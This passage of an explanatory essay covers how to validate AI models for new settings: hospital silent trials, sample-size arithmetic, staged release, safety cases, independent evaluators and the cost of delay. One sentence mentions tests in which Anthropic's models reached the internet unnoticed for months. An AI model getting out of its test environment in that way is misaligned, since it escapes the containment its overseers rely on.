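Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, and regularly afterwards. Researchers often choose external validation data because they are available, and companies then sell the model to hospitals quite unlike those in the test. Some models also use information about how a hospital works, so Youssef and colleagues would question how a model for predicting readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

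Under their proposal, a hospital first tests the model on past records and then runs it silently. It uses the results to adjust the model to its own patients. This helps, but the model's performance can still vary between hospitals, as it did with Epic's locally tuned sepsis model. After adjusting the model, the hospital needs new cases for the final test, as Kwong and colleagues collected for theirs.

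The proposal is a short letter, and it does not compare hospitals that test locally with hospitals that don't. Its case against relying on one external test is strong, but saying that external testing should be "replaced" goes too far. A company that sells to hundreds of hospitals needs to know how much performance varies among them, and so do its customers. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* offers the more flexible rule of matching the testing to the intended use. Local tests may be enough for a model that one hospital will use, but a model meant for many hospitals also needs tests across institutions.

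Cost is a serious objection to local testing. In 2024, Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, agreed that hospitals need to validate AI where they use it. But Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) quotes him saying he did not know "a single health system" in the country that could do so. In a study described in the University of Minnesota's *Research Brief*, 61% of hospitals had evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to do so. Poorer hospitals are the least able to run local tests, yet need them most because they more often buy models off the shelf. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reports that rural hospitals also lack enough staff and patients.

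A local test on too few patients can be almost meaningless. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated tests of various sizes. A common rule asks for at least 100 patients who have the outcome and 100 who do not. In one scenario, that minimum gave a 95% confidence interval for the AUC that was 0.14 wide on average. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 took 700 patients in each group. They also calculated that a study to check a model for blood clots in the leg, including whether its predicted risks were right, would need 2,430 people, 531 of them with a clot.

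Few hospitals could collect data on that many patients quickly. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital ran a model silently on all admissions to its heart services for six months, which gave it 1,052 cases. If the model had predicted a complication that affects 5% of patients, the hospital would have had only about 53 examples of that complication.

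However, a small test can catch a large failure. It takes far fewer than 700 obstructed kidneys to notice that a model classifies every kidney as obstructed, and 30 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 10%. A small hospital can use its own cases to check for large failures and rely on results from similar hospitals for a more precise estimate, much as Jang did with Waymo's cities.

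### Release in stages, with rules fixed in advance

Even a good silent trial leaves some doubt, so it makes sense to widen use gradually. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how the Duke Institute for Health Innovation does this. It sets performance targets before developing a model, then tests the model on past patients and, where possible, on more recent patients and those of its community hospitals. Only a model that passes goes on to a silent run. Duke also measures the work that a model creates, such as the number of alerts per shift. The new hospital in the example might plan these stages:

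| Stage | Use of the model | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silent, on 300 consecutive X-rays | At most one failure |
| 2 | Doctors see its answer for adults after recording their own | At most one failure in 300 adults |
| 3 | Doctors rely on it for adults at night, while it runs silently for children | 149 children in a row without a failure |
| 4 | Doctors rely on it for all patients at night | A new silent check after every update |

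Choosing a test involves a trade-off between the risk of passing a bad model and the risk of rejecting a good one. A model with a 2% failure rate would pass less than 2% of the time whether the test required no failures in 200 cases or at most one in 300. But a model with a 0.5% failure rate would pass the 200-case test only 37% of the time, compared with 56% for the 300-case test. The extra 100 cases make it possible to allow one failure, so fewer good models are rejected.

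The hospital has to set its rules before it sees the results. Suppose it requires 149 cases without a failure, the smallest number that supports a 2% bound. A model that fails exactly 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. If the team explains away each failure and starts again with new patients, the model has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Each explanation may sound reasonable, and some may be correct. For the same reason, the hospital should decide beforehand who judges whether an answer is wrong, and that person should not see the model's answer first.

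A stopping rule should also specify who has the authority to stop the system and what happens to patients or passengers when it stops. A hospital can go back overnight to its old way of reading X-rays, but a city that has closed half its bus routes because of driverless taxis can't restore them so easily.

Passing an early stage is weak evidence about conditions that appear only later. Stage 2 includes no children, so 300 good results there would not justify skipping the silent run for children. Small stages also miss very rare failures and failures that arise when many copies run at once, as when Waymo's cars stalled during the San Francisco power cut. Staging still limits how many people such a fault can hurt before someone notices it.

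### Safety cases

By this point, the hospital's decision rests on several assumptions, which are easy to lose track of. Safety engineers keep track of such assumptions by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, requires one for driverless vehicles. The developer has to state its claims, support each with evidence, and have the argument assessed independently, but the standard does not set a number of test miles or a pass mark.

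Part of a safety case for the X-ray model might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Half the patients are adults on the fixed machine, 30% are adults on the portable one and 20% are children | Last year's records | A monthly count well outside these shares |
| The model does as well here as at home | The silent trial | More than one failure in 300 cases |
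| The radiologists' answers are correct | Two radiologists read each X-ray separately | Patients who return with a fracture that both missed |
| The software is the version that the team tested | The supplier's version records | Any update |

Writing the assumptions down shows how quickly doubts add up. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of these four assumptions, and they are independent, it should be only 81% sure that all four hold. After release, the hospital can use the last column to decide what to monitor. UL 4600 likewise calls for developers to keep checking their assumptions against data from use.

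A safety case can be persuasive but wrong. The team that wants approval usually writes it, and people find it easier to collect support for a conclusion than to look for flaws in it. A safety case also cannot include an assumption that nobody has noticed. Before their silent trial, Kwong and colleagues would have had little reason to write "the images will be JPEG files". UL 4600 includes long lists of hazards and mistakes for developers to consider, which helps with problems that others have already met.

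### What independent evaluators can correct

An independent evaluator, who neither built the system nor gains from a good result, can remove several biases in a team's own tests. The evaluator can choose the cases, define failure and keep the test data secret. The *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*, from a 2021 workshop held by the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of the FERET evaluation of face recognition. Its organisers gave researchers part of the data for development and kept the rest for supervised tests, so no team could tune its program on the test pictures.

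An independent test does not necessarily cover more conditions than the team's own tests. The Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, has certified a service that tests medical models on data from hospitals in New York and Atlanta. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, the service measures performance on a nationally representative dataset but can't validate a model for a particular health system. A model could do well on that dataset and still fail at a hospital that saves its images in another format.

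For the heart models, the setting of a test seemed to matter more than who ran it. A customer who can afford only one more test should therefore usually prefer the team's own test in the new setting to an outsider's test in the old one, as long as they see every result.

Outsiders may also get too little access. At the NIST workshop, Jane Pinelis of the US Department of Defense said the department's testing has four parts: the algorithm on reserved data, its integration with other systems, its use by people, and trials in operation. An evaluator who receives only a copy of the model can do little beyond the first. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that people who devise tests work best alongside the developers. They then know the system better, but they may also be less willing to criticise it.

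Two AI companies have promised to embed outside evaluators, an arrangement meant to combine access with independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that AI companies do this, and he committed Anthropic to it. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see failed tests and abandoned versions that a company would not publish. Their value will depend on whether they can choose their own tests and publish unwelcome results. They could also come to share the company's blind spots. An outside firm that ran some of the tests in which Anthropic's models reached the internet also failed to notice the mistake for months.

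Illinois SB 315 requires an audit, which a company cannot lawfully skip, whereas it can abandon a pledge. How much an audit reveals about new conditions depends on what the auditor examines. If the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own safety procedures, and those procedures don't require tests in the new conditions, the company can pass without anyone having run one.

### The cost of waiting

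All this testing takes time, and people may suffer during the delay if the system is already better than what it would replace. Kalra and Groves made this argument for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They simulated American road deaths over several decades under policies that allowed driverless cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly every scenario, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more.

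The argument assumes that someone knows the cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate even a 20% reduction in deaths. A regulator who approves cars that seem 10% safer may therefore be approving cars that are more dangerous than people. A serious accident could also turn the public against the technology and delay better versions. And the people the cars put at greater risk, such as pedestrians, may not be the ones who benefit.

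The X-ray example supports both sides. The new hospital's doctors misread 3% of about 5,000 wrist X-rays a year, or about 150. Suppose the hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that the model's failure rate is 1% and a 20% chance that some hidden problem makes it 10%.

| Decision | Expected failures in the first year |
|---|---|
| Wait a year | 150 |
| Use the model at once | 140 |
| Run 300 silent cases, then use it only if at most one fails | 135 |
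| Run 300 silent cases, then use it if it seems better than the doctors | 75 |

The silent run takes three weeks. If the model is good, the delay causes about six extra failures. If the model is bad, it will fail in about 30 of the 300 cases, and the hospital will not use it for the rest of the year. The trial therefore prevents far more failures than it causes, and waiting a year for greater certainty would give up most of the benefit.

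The strict rule, which rejects a model that fails more than once in 300 cases, does almost as badly as waiting. A model with a 1% failure rate has an 80% chance of failing more than once in 300 cases, so the hospital would usually reject a model that makes a third as many mistakes as its doctors. Proof that the failure rate is below 2% is worth having if a mistake by the model does much more harm than a mistake by a doctor. Otherwise, the hospital should compare the model with its doctors.

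The result also depends on the 80% chance that the model is good, which is somebody's judgement, quite possibly the team's. If that chance were only 50%, using the model at once would lead to 275 expected failures, while a silent run followed by a comparison with the doctors would lead to about 103. A short trial becomes more valuable as the hospital's trust in the initial judgement falls.

A three-week trial is too short to show how often driverless cars are involved in fatal crashes. But a company can start with a few cars at low speeds and count all crashes and injuries, which are common enough to measure sooner. Kalra and Groves' argument is strongest against a regulator who demands near-perfection from a system that already has a record from this kind of limited driving. It gives little support to a company with no results from the conditions it wants to operate in.

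### Questions for a team that vouches for its system

A team with good evidence should be able to answer most of these questions with a number, a date or a name. "We don't know" is also useful, because it shows the team where to test next.

- What do you count as a failure, and how often does the current way of doing the job fail by the same definition?
- Which conditions will the system meet here, and how many trials and failures have you had in each?
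- How many separate settings do your results come from, and what were the best and the worst?
- Who chose the test cases, and who decided which answers were right?
- How many versions did you try before this one, and what have you changed since the tests?
- When you last moved the system somewhere new, what did you predict beforehand, and what happened?
- What share of our cases will be of a kind that you have never tested, and what will the system do with them?
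- Will you run it silently on our next 200 cases and show us every result?
- Which result would make you withdraw it, and who has the authority to do so?
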